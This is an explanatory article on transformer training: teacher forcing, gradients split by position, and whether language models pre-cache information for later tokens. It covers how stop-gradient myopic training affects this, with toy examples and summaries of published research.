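# Do language models trained on the next token prepare for later ones, and what happens when stop-gradients prevent it?

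## How a transformer is trained to predict the next token

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To generate text, we pick a piece according to those probabilities, append it to the text and run the program again. Most large language models today are transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating English into German and French.

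Training compares the model's probabilities with the piece of text that actually comes next in a human-written document, then adjusts the model to make that piece more probable. Each comparison involves only one next piece, but researchers who inspect trained transformers find that the numbers computed at one place in a text carry information about words further on. It is not obvious how much of that information is there because later predictions need it, or whether a change to training would remove it. The question is of interest partly because of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Some in that field have hoped that a model trained only for its immediate prediction would be safer or easier to understand.

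### Tokens, positions and hidden states

A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, usually a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. The English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. They built it by byte-pair encoding, which starts from small units such as single characters and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur side by side.

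*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, explains language models using the opening words of "So long and thanks for all the fish", a sentence from Douglas Adams's novels. If each word counts as one token, the full sentence has eight tokens, and each token's place in the sequence is called its position. "So" is at position 1, "thanks" at position 4 and "fish" at position 8.

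The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per position, called the hidden state of that position at that layer. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the hidden state of position $i$ at layer $l$ as $h_i^{(l)}$, where $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $h_i^{(L)}$ is the hidden state after the last of $L$ layers. Their models range from 8 layers with hidden states of 512 numbers to 48 layers with hidden states of 1,600 numbers.

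The hidden states form a grid, with the eight positions running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. In each layer, an attention step brings information into each column from other columns, and then a feed-forward step, a small neural network, processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers so far, which is why *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

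At the top of each column, the model turns the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token. The model does this at every position, so it makes one prediction after "So", another after "So long", and so on.

### What a position reads from earlier ones

Without attention, no column could use information from the others. Elhage and colleagues show that in the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, the model can at best reproduce how often each token follows any given token. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but at position 7 of the example it would have only the word "the" to predict from, and almost any noun can follow "the".

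Attention lets position 7 use the six words before it. In each layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at every position by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives three new vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position 7 is compared with the keys at positions 1 to 7 by taking dot products, and a high dot product means a good match. The softmax converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights:

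$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $i$ is the position that reads, $j$ is a position it reads from, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing too large for the softmax to train well. If the query at "the" matches the key at "thanks" well enough that $a_{74} = 0.7$, the value vector from position 4 gets a weight of 0.7 in $o_7$. The layer then multiplies $o_i$ by a final matrix and adds the result to the hidden state. Real models run several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer, and each head has its own matrices; Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads.

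The attention is causal because the sums stop at $j = i$, so each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. In practice, the program sets the match scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Information moves only up a column or, through keys and values, to columns on its right. The query at position 4 is used only at position 4, but every later position can read the key and value that position 4 produces in each layer. Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state below, so position 7 in the second layer can use whatever the first layer worked out at "thanks", not just the identity of the word. A hidden state in the middle of the stack therefore has two uses, as Monea and colleagues stress. It is a step towards the prediction at its own position, and the next layer computes from it the keys and values that all later positions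 can read. The hidden state after the last layer has only the first use, because no layer follows to compute keys and values from it.

### The loss, and teacher forcing

Training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure how bad each prediction was. For a language model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is in nats when the logarithm is natural.

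Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model's scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax turns these into probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. The text continues with "all", so the loss at position 5 is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$ nats. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.53 nats. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and each additional nat corresponds to dividing that probability by about 2.7.

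A model that assigned equal probability to each of 37,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.5 nats at every position. The ordinary transformers that Monea and colleagues trained on educational web pages reached 3.11 nats per token on unseen text at 53 million parameters and 2.46 at 1.7 billion. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities for the correct token of about 4.5 and 8.6 percent, respectively. Even differences of a few hundredths of a nat can matter in this field.

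The loss for a whole text is the sum over its positions. With $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $T$ for the length of the text,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\ln p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i).$$

Many authors divide by the number of positions and report an average, which changes the scale and nothing else. In the example the sum has seven terms:

| Position | Token there | Positions it can read | Token its loss scores |
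|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So | 1 | long |
| 2 | long | 1–2 | and |
| 3 | and | 1–3 | thanks |
| 4 | thanks | 1–4 | for |
| 5 | for | 1–5 | all |
| 6 | all | 1–6 | the |
| 7 | the | 1–7 | fish |

Position 8 contributes a term to $\mathcal{L}$ only if the text continues. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, $\mathcal{L}$ is also the negative log probability of the whole sentence given its first word. Lowering the total next-token loss is therefore the same as making the whole sentence more probable given that word.

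Each prediction in the table is conditioned on the true earlier tokens, whatever the model itself would have produced. This is called teacher forcing. If the model in the toy case had put its highest probability on "the" instead of "all", training would still place "all" at position 6, because that is what the text contains, and the next prediction would start from there. When a model is generating text, there is no true continuation to use, so the token it produces at one position becomes its input at the next.

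Teacher forcing also makes training fast. All the inputs are known beforehand, so the computer can process every position of a text in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a paper that treats training as a form of data compression, contrasts this with generation, where each new token needs its own forward pass. Processing all positions at once also makes causal attention necessary, because the correct answer to each prediction is in the input, one position to the right. If position 5 could read position 6, the model could copy "all" instead of learning to predict it.

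This procedure is pretraining, the first of the three stages that Jurafsky and Martin distinguish. The second, instruction tuning, uses the same loss on instructions paired with good responses. In the third, preference alignment, people pick the better of two continuations, and developers train the model towards it by reinforcement learning or a related method. What follows is about pretraining unless it mentions another stage.

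### Gradients and shared weights

The learned numbers in the matrices and embeddings are the model's weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ with $\theta$ for all the weights together, lists for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

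$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Monea and colleagues average over roughly 400,000 tokens of text for each such step, and they use a refinement of the rule that adapts the step size for each weight.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards through the operations of the forward pass, applying the chain rule at each one. For cross-entropy after a softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's score is the probability the model assigned to that token, minus one if the token was the correct one. In the toy case that gives −0.56 for "all" and +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08 for the other three words. A negative derivative means that raising the score lowers the loss, so the score of "all" should go up and the rest should come down. Moving the scores by these amounts in these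 directions would raise the probability of "all" from 44 to about 64 percent. But training can only change the scores by changing the weights, so backpropagation continues from these four derivatives to the hidden state that produced the scores, then to the layers that produced the hidden state, computing how each weight affected the loss.

A transformer does not have separate weights for separate positions. The matrices differ from layer to layer, but within a layer the model applies the same ones to "So", to "thanks" and to "fish". This is weight sharing, and it complicates the question of what any one position has learned. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, handle it with a useful fiction: imagine that position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of all the weights, compute the gradient for each copy, then remember that the copies are really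 one. The gradient for the shared weights is then the sum

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L},$$

with every copy set to the same $\theta$. If the uses of a weight at positions 2 and 5 pull it in opposite directions, it gets the compromise. And an update prompted entirely by what happened at position 5 will change the computation at position 2 as well, whether or not the change is of any use there.

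### Stopping a gradient

Since backpropagation follows the operations of the forward pass in reverse, a programmer can block it at a chosen point. The tool for this is the stop-gradient. In the words of the documentation for JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, the operation "returns argument x unchanged", but differentiation treats the result as a constant. The documentation's example fits on one line. The derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6, whereas

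`jax.grad(lambda x: jax.lax.stop_gradient(x)**2)(3.)`

returns 0, as an older page of the JAX documentation shows. The square is still 9. Only the information about how it depends on $x$ has gone.

A stop-gradient can block one route for the gradient and leave another open. Write $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient and consider $x \cdot \mathrm{sg}(x)$. At $x = 3$ its value is again 9, but its derivative is 3 because the second factor is treated as a constant. A stop-gradient inside a transformer works the same way. Each position still receives the same values in the forward pass, but no gradient passes back through the blocked route to the computation that produced them. The weights used in that computation may still change because of gradients that arrive by other routes.

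### The question

At position 4, "thanks", the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "for", which is an easy guess after "thanks". If the hidden state there also recorded that the sentence is a joke from a particular novel, that would hardly help predict "for", but it would help a great deal three positions later, when the word to predict is "fish".

Wu and colleagues ask why transformers store information at one position that later positions use, when the loss at each position depends only on the immediate prediction. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) ask more generally how next-token training produces features that don't help predict the next token. One of their examples is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its hidden states also represent squares that don't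 affect which moves are legal next.

Why would a model compute something at one position that is useful only for predicting later tokens? One possible reason is the off-diagonal gradient, the part of the training signal that runs from the loss at a later position to the computation at an earlier one. Myopic training uses stop-gradients to remove that part. If this is the reason, would a model trained myopically stop doing such computation?

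## How errors at later tokens shape earlier representations

Wu and colleagues arrange the whole training signal in a grid. Each entry measures how a change to the computation at one position in a text would affect the loss at the same position or another one. The "off-diagonal" entries, where the two positions differ, are the part of the signal that could make a model prepare for later tokens.

### Splitting the gradient by position

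The derivation starts from the fiction in which each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of all the weights. The total gradient is then the sum of the gradients for the copies. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is also a sum, with one term $\ell_j$ for each prediction. Because attention is causal, the prediction at position $j$ depends only on the copies $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_j$, and a change to $\theta_i$ has no effect on any loss at a position before $i$. Dropping those zero terms leaves

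$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \; \sum_{j=i}^{T-1} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j ,$$

with every copy set to the same $\theta$ at the end. Here $i$ is the position that computes and $j$ is the position whose prediction the loss scores. The terms with $j = i$ form the diagonal: they measure how the computation at a position affects the prediction at that same position. The terms with $j > i$ make up the off-diagonal gradient.

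For the last four predictions in "So long and thanks for all the fish", the grid looks like this:

| Weights used at | Loss on "for" ($\ell_4$) | Loss on "all" ($\ell_5$) | Loss on "the" ($\ell_6$) | Loss on "fish" ($\ell_7$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, "thanks" | present | later | later | later |
| 5, "for" | 0 | present | later | later |
| 6, "all" | 0 | 0 | present | later |
| 7, "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | present |

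The copy of the weights at "thanks" gets four terms, three of them from words after "for". The whole sentence has seven losses and therefore 28 terms, 7 on the diagonal and 21 off it. With 64 losses, there would be 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 off it. Most of the grid therefore concerns later tokens, though these counts don't measure how large the terms are.

In a real model the copies are one set of weights, and gradient descent uses only the sum of all the terms. Differentiating the total loss over a text produces the off-diagonal terms without a special objective for later tokens.

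### The route through attention

The loss on "fish" can affect the computation at "thanks" only through attention, because nothing else connects the two columns. Backpropagation starts at $\ell_7$ and moves down column 7. At each attention step it reaches $o_7$, the weighted average of the values that position 7 read. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $o_7$, then the derivative with respect to the value vector from position 4 is $a_{74}\, g$, because that vector entered the average with weight $a_{74}$. If $a_{74} = 0.7$, "thanks" gets 70 percent of the gradient at $o_7$. Backpropagation then continues into the hidden state from which the layer computed that value, and down column 4 through the layers below.

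A second route runs through the key. Write $s_{74}$ for the match score between the query at position 7 and the key at position 4. Raising this score moves the average towards the value at position 4:

$$\frac{\partial o_7}{\partial s_{74}} = a_{74}\,(v_4 - o_7).$$

Training adjusts the key so that "thanks" becomes easier to find if such a move would lower the loss on "fish", and harder to find if it would raise the loss.

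Both expressions contain the factor $a_{74}$, so a position gets almost no training signal from later positions that barely attend to it, even if it would be a convenient place to store information. This is rarely a problem at the start of training, because small random weights give small match scores, which spread attention almost evenly. Later in training, a position tends to get more signal from the positions that already attend to it.

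The error signal can also reach an earlier position through the positions in between. Wu and colleagues write the dependence of one position on an earlier one as a sum over all the paths between them. There are four paths from position 7 back to position 4: direct, through 6, through 5, and through 6 then 5. Each hop uses the attention step of a different layer, so the path through both 6 and 5 needs at least three layers.

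All of this applies to every hidden state except the last one in each column. No later position uses that one, so at "thanks" it gets a gradient only from $\ell_4$, while the hidden states below it also get gradients from later losses. In a 12-layer model, each column has 13 hidden states, including the embedding, and 12 of them can get gradients from later losses.

In the limiting case of a one-layer model, the only attention step reads embeddings, which depend on the token and perhaps its position but not on the rest of the text. Later positions therefore can't read anything the model computed from context at an earlier position.

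### Three toy cases

How the later signal changes a hidden state depends on how the present and later losses are related. We can see the possibilities in a simplified example with one present loss, one later loss, and a hidden state of one or two numbers that start at 0. Ordinary training follows the gradient of both losses. To cut the later signal, we follow only the gradient of the present loss, but still include both losses when we measure the result.

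Suppose the position stores a single shared number $h$, the present loss is $(h-1)^2$ and the later loss is $(h-3)^2$. The derivatives are $2(h-1)$ and $2(h-3)$. At $h = 0$ they are −2 and −6, so both losses fall if $h$ goes up. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training moves $h$ to 0.8 and then to 1.28. There the derivatives have opposite signs, because lowering $h$ would now reduce the present loss while raising it would still reduce the later one. Training continues until the derivatives cancel at $h = 2$, where each loss is 1 and the total is 2. If a stop-gradient blocks the later loss's derivative, $h$ settles at 1. The present loss is then 0 and the later loss is 4, for a total of 4.

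Now suppose the position has two separate numbers, $a$ and $b$, with a present loss of $(a-1)^2$ and a later loss of $(b-3)^2$. Ordinary training takes $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 3, and both losses reach 0. If a stop-gradient blocks the later loss's gradient, $a$ still goes to 1, so the present prediction is just as good. But the present loss doesn't depend on $b$, so its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. $b$ therefore stays at its starting value of 0, and the later loss stays at 9.

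Finally, suppose both losses have the same target, so that each is $(a-1)^2$. The gradient is twice as large without the stop-gradient, so ordinary training converges faster, with a first step to 0.4 instead of 0.2. Both versions end at $a = 1$ with a total loss of 0, so the stop-gradient doesn't raise the final loss.

| Case | Ordinary training: present + later loss | Later signal cut: present + later loss |
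|---|---|---|
| One shared number | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Two separate numbers | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Same target | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Wu and colleagues introduced two terms for the distinction in the table. Pre-caching means computing something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it does not help the present prediction. The number $b$ is the clearest example. Breadcrumbs are features that a position computes for its present prediction and that also happen to help later ones, like $a$ in the same-target case. Wu and colleagues call pre-caching "deliberate" and breadcrumbs "unintentional", using quotation marks for both words. The two differ in which losses are needed to produce the feature, so the distinction does not require the model to have intentions.

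The same-target case also shows that an off-diagonal gradient alone does not establish pre-caching. The later loss contributes half of the gradient on $a$, yet $a$ would have reached the same value without it. To find out whether a feature depends on later losses, we have to ask what training would have produced without them.

### When preparation costs the present prediction

Ordinary training made the present prediction worse than it could have been, because one number was used to reduce two losses with different targets. When the position had a second number, it could prepare for the later prediction without making the present one worse. A model can therefore prepare for later tokens without losing accuracy on the next one.

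In the AI Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) claims that a transformer will give up some accuracy on the next token to improve accuracy on later ones, and that it will use most of its computation for later tokens whenever the next one is easy. In the comments, David Krueger asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity. Caspar Oesterheld answered that it would not, and that he did not take janus to be claiming so. He read janus as saying that some intermediate computations serve both the next token and, for instance, the twentieth, and that there is a trade-off between the two only because capacity is limited.

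Oesterheld illustrates the point with a model in which a function $f$ turns an input $x$ into an internal representation. A second function, $g_1$, predicts a first output from that representation, and a third, $g_2$, predicts a second output from the representation and the true first output. Training adjusts $f$ to improve both predictions. If $f$ is small or outputs only a few numbers, training can reduce accuracy on the first prediction in exchange for a larger gain on the second, a tradeoff that would be unnecessary with a large enough $f$.

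The shared-number case can also reproduce the claim about easy tokens. Suppose the next token is so easy that the present loss barely depends on $h$, say $0.1\,(h-1)^2$. Ordinary training now settles at about $h = 2.82$ instead of 2, with a present loss of 0.33 and a later loss of 0.03. The compromise moves most of the way to the later target because moving there now raises the present loss much less.

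Real hidden states hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but they can still keep only a limited number of features distinct, and the layers have a limited number of weights for computing those features. Monea and colleagues think the conflict is serious enough to redesign the transformer. Their architecture separates the state that later positions read from the computation of the present prediction. It did better at every model size than two alternatives that insert extra tokens, which add computation without separating the two. This fits the idea that the two uses of a hidden state compete, but the evidence is indirect because the new architecture could also have helped for other reasons.

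Wu and colleagues call the loss that myopic training adds the myopia gap, and they split it into two parts. The "myopia bonus" is how much myopic training lowers the loss on the present prediction, and the "myopia malus" is how much it raises the loss on later ones. In the shared-number case, the bonus is 1 and the malus is 3, so the gap is 2. With two separate numbers, the bonus is 0 and the malus is 9.

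If blocking gradients from later tokens raises the total loss only slightly, that shows a model can do almost as well without pre-caching, but not that an ordinarily trained model does little of it. Suppose a position gives a share $s$ of its capacity to the later prediction, with a present loss of $s$ and a later loss of $1.1\,(1-s)$. Ordinary training pushes $s$ to 1, where the total loss is 1. Blocking the gradient from the later loss leaves $s$ at 0, where the total is 1.1. The totals differ by only 0.1, even though the first model gives all of the position's capacity to the later prediction and the second gives none.

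The toy cases also overstate the harm of cutting the signal, because the later position in them has no way to compensate. Suppose the later position can add a number $c$ of its own, so that its loss becomes $(b + c - 3)^2$. That loss trains $c$ even when we cut the signal to the earlier position. With $b$ stuck at 0, $c$ grows to 3 and the loss falls to 0. If the later position lacks the capacity for that and $c$ can reach only 1, the loss falls to 4, compared with 9 without $c$.

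If no earlier position in a transformer has recorded that "So long and thanks for all the" begins the title of a Douglas Adams novel, position 7 can still attend to the earlier words and identify the title in its own layers. But it has no more layers than any other position, and it also needs them for the rest of its prediction. Blocking the gradient from later errors therefore harms prediction less when later positions can do more of the missing preparation themselves.

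### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

So far, each feature has appeared at only one position. In the two-number case, $b$ stayed at 0 because the cut blocked the gradient from the only loss that could change it. Now suppose the same weight also sets $b$ at another position in the text, where $b$ helps predict the next token and the loss is $(b-3)^2$. Training on that loss moves $b$ to 3 there, and since both positions use the same weight, $b$ becomes 3 at the first position too, despite the cut. A later position can then read $b$ from the first position, although no later loss helped create it.

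Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. The model learns a feature for positions where it is needed, and because the same weights apply at every position, the feature also appears where it is not needed. Unlike a breadcrumb, which is useful for the present prediction at the position that holds it, a shared feature may be of no use at the position where it appears.

To separate the possible origins of a feature, they pick one hidden state, at position $i$ and layer $k$, and sort the gradient by the route it takes. Let $\ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$ be the loss at position $j$ when we put a stop-gradient on that single hidden state. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$ lacks everything that would have flowed back through $h_i^{(k)}$. Subtracting it from the full gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_j$ therefore leaves exactly the part that does flow through $h_i^{(k)}$. This gives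 three components:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\,\mathrm{sg}}, \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j > i} \left( \nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}} \right), \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct component is the gradient of the loss at position $i$ that flows through the chosen hidden state. The pre-cached component is the gradient of losses at later positions that flows through the same hidden state, which it reaches through attention. The shared component is the gradient that bypasses the hidden state. When we add the three, the stop-gradient terms for position $i$ and all later positions cancel. Losses before position $i$ don't depend on the chosen hidden state, so the stop-gradient leaves their gradients unchanged, and the shared component contains them in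 full. The sum is therefore the total gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$.

A weight change is direct when the gradient of the loss on "for" passes through the hidden state at "thanks" after some middle layer. It is pre-cached when the gradient comes from the loss on "fish" and reaches that state through attention. The loss on "long", at position 1, can't depend on anything computed at "thanks", so the weight change it causes is entirely shared. That change still affects the computation at "thanks" because every position uses the same weights.

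This split differs from the grid's division into diagonal and off-diagonal terms. The grid sorts terms by the position at which the model used a weight, while Rofin and colleagues sort them by whether the signal passed through one particular hidden state. For example, the gradient of the loss on "for" might pass through the hidden state at "thanks", then through a lower attention step to "long", and adjust the computation there. In the grid this is an off-diagonal term, with $i = 2$ and $j = 4$. In the three-way split it is direct, because it comes from the present loss at "thanks" and passes through the chosen hidden state.

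The term "pre-cached" describes only a route, and the signal on that route may strengthen a feature that the present prediction would have produced anyway, as in the same-target case. To measure how much each component contributed to a given feature, Rofin and colleagues compute an additional quantity, influence, over all of training.

### Why circuits with two attention steps need the pre-cached part

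A circuit is a group of a model's operations that together carry out some task. Suppose a text begins with random letters and the model must later name the letter that most often followed "A". A circuit of two attention steps can do this. In a lower layer, each position attends to the one before it and records whether the letter there was "A". In a higher layer, the position where the model must answer attends to all the positions marked as following "A", and the model outputs the most common letter among them.

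In the random part of the text, every letter is equally likely to come next, so knowing that the previous letter was "A" doesn't help predict the next one. The direct component therefore doesn't train the model to make the mark. Circuit sharing can produce it only if the mark is useful for immediate prediction at some other position. Otherwise, the mark must come from the pre-cached component. The loss at the answering position falls when the marks are present, and the gradient of that loss passes back through the higher attention step to the positions that should make them.

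Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer models on this task, which they call Conditioned Majority, using a vocabulary of three tokens and ten random tokens before the answers began. Ordinarily trained models got the first answer right 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for myopically trained ones. The researchers also trained models with one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest, which blocks circuit sharing between the two parts but leaves the gradient through attention intact. These models scored 100 percent. No prediction at the first ten positions needed the mark, but the weights there could still learn to make it from the gradient that came back through attention.

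Earlier positions have nothing to prepare, however, when a single attention step is enough for the task. If the task is only to name the most common letter so far, the answering position can attend to the letters directly and count them, because their embeddings already identify them.

The argument applies to a circuit with two attention steps only if the result of the lower step is useless for the immediate prediction wherever the model computes it. In ordinary English, knowing the previous word usually helps to predict the next one, so the direct component can train a model to record it. A higher attention step could then use the record as a breadcrumb. Rofin and colleagues say that myopic training makes "many" such constructions impossible to learn, and that qualifier seems right.

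### How large the later part is

A counting argument suggests that later tokens should dominate the training of keys and values. The key and value at each position are used by that position and every later one. In a text of $N$ positions, that makes an average of $(N-1)/2$ later positions for each current one, or 31.5 when $N = 64$. A position also gains little from attending to itself, because its hidden state already contains the information in its value. If an attention layer could attend only to its own position, it would amount to a linear transformation of the vector there.

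A measurement by Wu and colleagues seems to contradict this. They used published copies of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, from many points in its training. For each copy, they computed the part of the gradient that comes from the present token and the part that comes from later ones, and compared their norms, or overall lengths. The part from the present token was consistently larger, and they concluded that each position's effect on its own next-token prediction dominates training.

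The two results are compatible because they assign the key and value weights to different positions. When position 7 attends to position 4, the layer multiplies the hidden state at "thanks" by the key and value matrices. In the counting argument, this multiplication belongs to position 4, so a gradient on these matrices from the loss on "fish" counts as a signal from the future. Wu and colleagues assign the multiplication to position 7, so they count the same gradient in the present part. They count a gradient as coming from a later token only if it continues past the matrices, into the hidden state at "thanks" and the computation that produced it.

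In a scalar example, the value is $w h$, where $h$ is the earlier hidden state and $w$ is the value weight, and the later loss is $(w h - 3)^2$. At $w = h = 1$, the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $h$ are both −4. Both come from the later loss, so under the counting argument the signal to $w$ is a future one. Wu and colleagues count the −4 on $w$ as "present" and only the −4 on $h$ as "future".

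The measurement covers all the model's weights, including the feed-forward layers and embeddings, while the counting argument is only about keys and values. We can't work out the balance for the key and value matrices from a single pair of norms taken over all the weights. The measurement therefore doesn't refute the counting argument, but it does rule out the stronger conclusion that later tokens dominate the whole gradient in Wu and colleagues' sense.

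The size of the gradient reaching a representation can't be estimated well by counting the positions that attend to it, because each position's signal is multiplied by its attention weight, and a position's weights sum to one however many positions it attends to. If every position in a text of 64 spread its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, about 4.7 of the 64 units of attention would go to the positions themselves and 59.3 to earlier ones. That ratio is 12.5 to one, compared with 31.5 to one from counting. Gradients from different positions can also partly cancel, and they add up fully only when they point in the same direction. If three later losses in the shared-number case all had their minimum at 3, ordinary training would settle at $h = 2.5$ instead of 2.

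Even an exact ratio of gradient norms would be a poor measure of how much pre-caching a model does. Suppose we shrink the later loss in the example with two separate numbers to a hundredth of its size, $0.01\,(b-3)^2$. At the start, the gradient on $b$ is −0.06, compared with −2 on $a$. With a step size of 0.1, $b$ takes about 1,150 steps to cover 90 percent of the distance to 3, instead of 11. It still approaches 3 because the present loss does not pull it away. Similarly, a model can learn a feature from a weak signal from later tokens if training is long enough and nothing opposes that signal.

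## Why training rewards useful representations but not steering the text

The loss on a later token can change what a transformer computes at an earlier position. But next-token training on human-written text does not reward the model for favouring less likely words that lead into text it can predict easily, though some other kinds of training do.

### Three kinds of myopia

People who call a language model "non-myopic" may mean that it works out something about later text because this helps it predict the next token. A writer has to know which word comes next to choose between "a" and "an", so a model can predict the article better if it can guess that word. In an informal test, GPT-3 was more likely to predict "a" than "an" after a description of a tiger in a zoo. After a description of an orangutan, its predictions split about 55 to 45 between the two articles, perhaps because "a orangutan"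 appears in plenty of published text. The two descriptions also differed in other ways, so the test is only suggestive.

They may instead mean that the model pre-caches, or that it picks outputs that make the following text easier to predict. A model could do either of the first two without picking outputs for that reason.

janus distinguishes three kinds of myopia, one for the absence of each:

| Kind of myopia | What it means | Does next-token training on human text push towards it? |
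|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The model computes nothing about what lies beyond the next token | No, because such information often improves the next prediction |
| Value or prediction myopia | Only the accuracy of the immediate prediction counts | No, because later losses also train earlier hidden states |
| Consequence-blindness | The model chooses outputs without regard to their effects on what comes later | Yes, if the training text does not depend on the model's outputs |

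The post's example for the first row is chess. To predict a strong player's next move, a model may have to work out how the opponent would reply several moves ahead. (Who wrote the post is not entirely clear. Commenters treat janus as the author, but the text thanks janus as a reviewer, and a closing note credits GPT-4 with most of the wording.)

Preparing for "fish" may make the model somewhat less accurate at predicting "for" when the hidden state has too little room for both. But training still pushes the model to make the best guess about "for" that the hidden state allows, and nothing in the loss pushes that guess towards words that are easy to continue.

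### Why a distorted prediction doesn't pay

Under teacher forcing, the input at position 5 is "for" no matter what the model predicts after "thanks", so the output at position 4 affects only the loss at position 4.

We can see the consequence in the gradient. Let $u_i(v)$ be the score that the model gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $q_i(v)$ the resulting probability. No later loss depends on these scores directly, so

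$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i(v)} = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_i(v)} = q_i(v) - \mathbf{1}[x_{i+1} = v],$$

where the last term is 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Now average this over all the texts that begin in the same way. The result is $q_i(v) - p(v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i)$, where $p$ is how often $v$ really comes next. It is zero for every token only when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If the model shades a prediction in any other direction, the loss on that prediction rises and no later loss falls in return.

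In a hypothetical corpus, "this" occurs 10,000 times. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times. Once, it is followed by an odd string of symbols and then the letter "a" repeated hundreds of times, which is very easy to predict. A well-calibrated model gives the symbols a probability of 0.01 percent after "this". Raising that to 10 percent would increase its average loss after "this" by about 0.105 nats. The easy run of letters would be no more common in training, because the other 9,999 texts would still continue in ordinary English. The model would reach the run more often only when generating text, one time in ten after "this", and pretraining does not score generated text.

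A model with enough capacity minimises the total loss over a sequence by getting every next-token probability right, so training it for the whole sequence favours the same predictions as training it for each token alone.

This argument is about what training rewards, and janus points out that a myopic training goal doesn't guarantee a myopic model, because training can produce a model that works towards a different goal. Consequence-blindness also doesn't limit what the model's text can contain. If people in the training text scheme and plan, an accurate model of that text will predict scheming and planning.

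### One encoder and two predictors

Oesterheld's toy model, with its shared encoder $f$ and two predictors, makes the same separation without any attention. Write $y$ for the representation of the input $x$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the true first and second outputs:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat z_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat z_2 = g_2(y, z_1).$$

The first loss trains the encoder $f$ and $g_1$, and the second trains $f$ and $g_2$. Training $f$ may therefore worsen one prediction to improve the other, but $g_1$ gets no gradient from the second loss, and its output never reaches $g_2$.

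In one of Oesterheld's examples, $z_2$ is always 0 after $z_1 = 0$ but hard to predict after $z_1 = 1$. Suppose that for a given $x$ the two values of $z_1$ are equally common, and that $z_2$ takes one of eight equally likely values after $z_1 = 1$. If $g_1$ gives each value of $z_1$ a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 nats. The loss on $z_2$ is 0 half the time and 2.08 the other half, which averages 1.04, for a total of 1.73. If $g_1$ instead puts 90 percent on 0, its loss rises to 1.20, while the loss on $z_2$ stays at 1.04 because the data haven't changed, so the total rises to 2.24.

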